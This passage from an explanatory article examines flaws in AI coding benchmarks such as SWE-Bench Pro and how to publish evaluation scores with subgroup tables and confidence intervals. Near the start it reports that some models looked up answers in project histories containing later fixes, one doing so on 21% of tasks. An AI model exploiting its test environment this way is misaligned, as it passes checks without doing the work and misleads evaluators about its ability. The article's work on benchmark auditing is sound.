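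Morph describes a user's report about a task from the music server Navidrome, in which the instructions ask for a function to return an empty value but the test expects "1". A model that follows the instructions fails. A model might pass by remembering the original fix, guessing from the surrounding code, or finding the answer in the test environment.

Some models found answers in copies of the projects' histories that included the later fixes. Morph cites a user's test in which Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21% of 100 tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes hiding the history and blocking access to GitHub before testing models. In those tests, GPT-5.4's score also varied with the scaffold, from 50.5% with a plain command line to 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

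Keeping a task off the internet does not prevent a model from finding a fix stored beside the code. A commercial set with the same kind of test environment would have the same leak.

Scale AI released a second version of the public set in September 2026, with 642 tasks, no internet access for agents and a separate environment for grading. It has 89 fewer tasks than the first version, in which OpenAI had judged at least 200 tasks broken. Unless Scale AI also added new tasks, it must have repaired or kept at least 111 of the tasks OpenAI judged broken. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

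### Hidden tests that outsiders can't check

OpenAI could audit the public set because anyone can download it. Outsiders can't audit the commercial set, which may have as many faults or more. Suppose a model solves 60% of sound tasks and no broken ones. If 30% of public tasks and 45% of commercial ones are broken, it scores 42% on the public set and 33% on the commercial one. The 9-point gap would come entirely from the commercial set's larger share of broken tasks, though it would look like poor transfer to private code.

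The problem is worse when a developer writes the hidden test and reports its own model's score. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal "Expert-SWE" benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and nothing about how it chose or checked the tasks. Ganhotra wants the same published audits for internal benchmarks as for public ones.

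Hiding test items is still worthwhile, because a score on a public set can't show whether the model has memorised the items. The benefit depends on keeping the test out of the developer's hands and having someone other than the holder check it. An independent reviewer could inspect a random sample of the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the fault rate. The holder can also publish old items as it replaces them, so that outsiders can check past scores. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend rotating hidden subsets.

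### A table to publish with the score

Suppose the accounting firm tests a model on 600 enquiries from three offices and holds back 200 from a fourth. The model answers 468 of the 600 correctly, or 78%. Instead of publishing only that number, the firm could publish this table, with Wilson intervals:

| Group | Items | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three offices** | 600 | 78% | 75% to 81% |
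| Source: office A | 200 | 82% | 76% to 87% |
| Source: office B | 200 | 79% | 73% to 84% |
| Source: office C | 200 | 73% | 66% to 79% |
| Domain: personal tax | 360 | 81% | 77% to 85% |
| Domain: business tax | 200 | 76% | 70% to 81% |
| Domain: inheritance tax | 40 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| Language: English | 540 | 79% | 75% to 82% |
| Language: Portuguese | 60 | 68% | 56% to 79% |
| Period: before the model's training cutoff | 450 | 80% | 76% to 83% |
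| Period: after the cutoff | 150 | 72% | 64% to 79% |
| **Lowest group: inheritance tax** | 40 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| **Held-out office D** | 200 | 69% | 62% to 75% |
| **Gap between the three offices and office D** | – | 9 points | 2 to 16 points |

Below the table, the firm states how it chose the items: "200 enquiries drawn at random from each office's records for last year, without looking at any model's answers." It adds that it tested the model on office D only once, after choosing the model's settings, and lists any limits on time, cost or tools.

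The 9-point gap applies to office D. One held-out office can't show how much accuracy varies among untested offices, so the interval is too narrow for a claim about new offices in general.

The rows also overlap, because each of the 600 enquiries appears once under source, domain, language and period. If most of the Portuguese enquiries came from office C, the two low scores could have a single cause. To separate the effect of language from that of office, a firm would need enough Portuguese enquiries from the other offices.

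Dividing a test into small groups increases the sampling error in each score. If a model had a true accuracy of 78% on each of ten separate groups of 40 items, its lowest group score would still average about 68%. Picking the worst group therefore exaggerates the model's weakness, just as picking the best of several models by test score exaggerates that model's strength.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) shows the problem in a real hidden test, which uses private company code but has only ten tasks. The best setup, Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's coding tool, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, which works out to eight attempts per task. Treating all 80 attempts as independent gives an interval of roughly 29% to 50%. If the model either always or never solved a given task, only the ten tasks would count as independent, and the interval would widen to about 16% to 68%. The true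 uncertainty lies between these two cases.

The inheritance tax score deserves a follow-up. A model with 78% accuracy would score 60% or lower on 40 items less than 1% of the time. But the firm noticed this group only because it scored lowest of ten, and even if all ten groups were that small, the chance of at least one such score would be about 8%. Testing about 190 inheritance enquiries would cut the margin of error from 15 points to 7, and the firm should use new enquiries rather than include the original 40.
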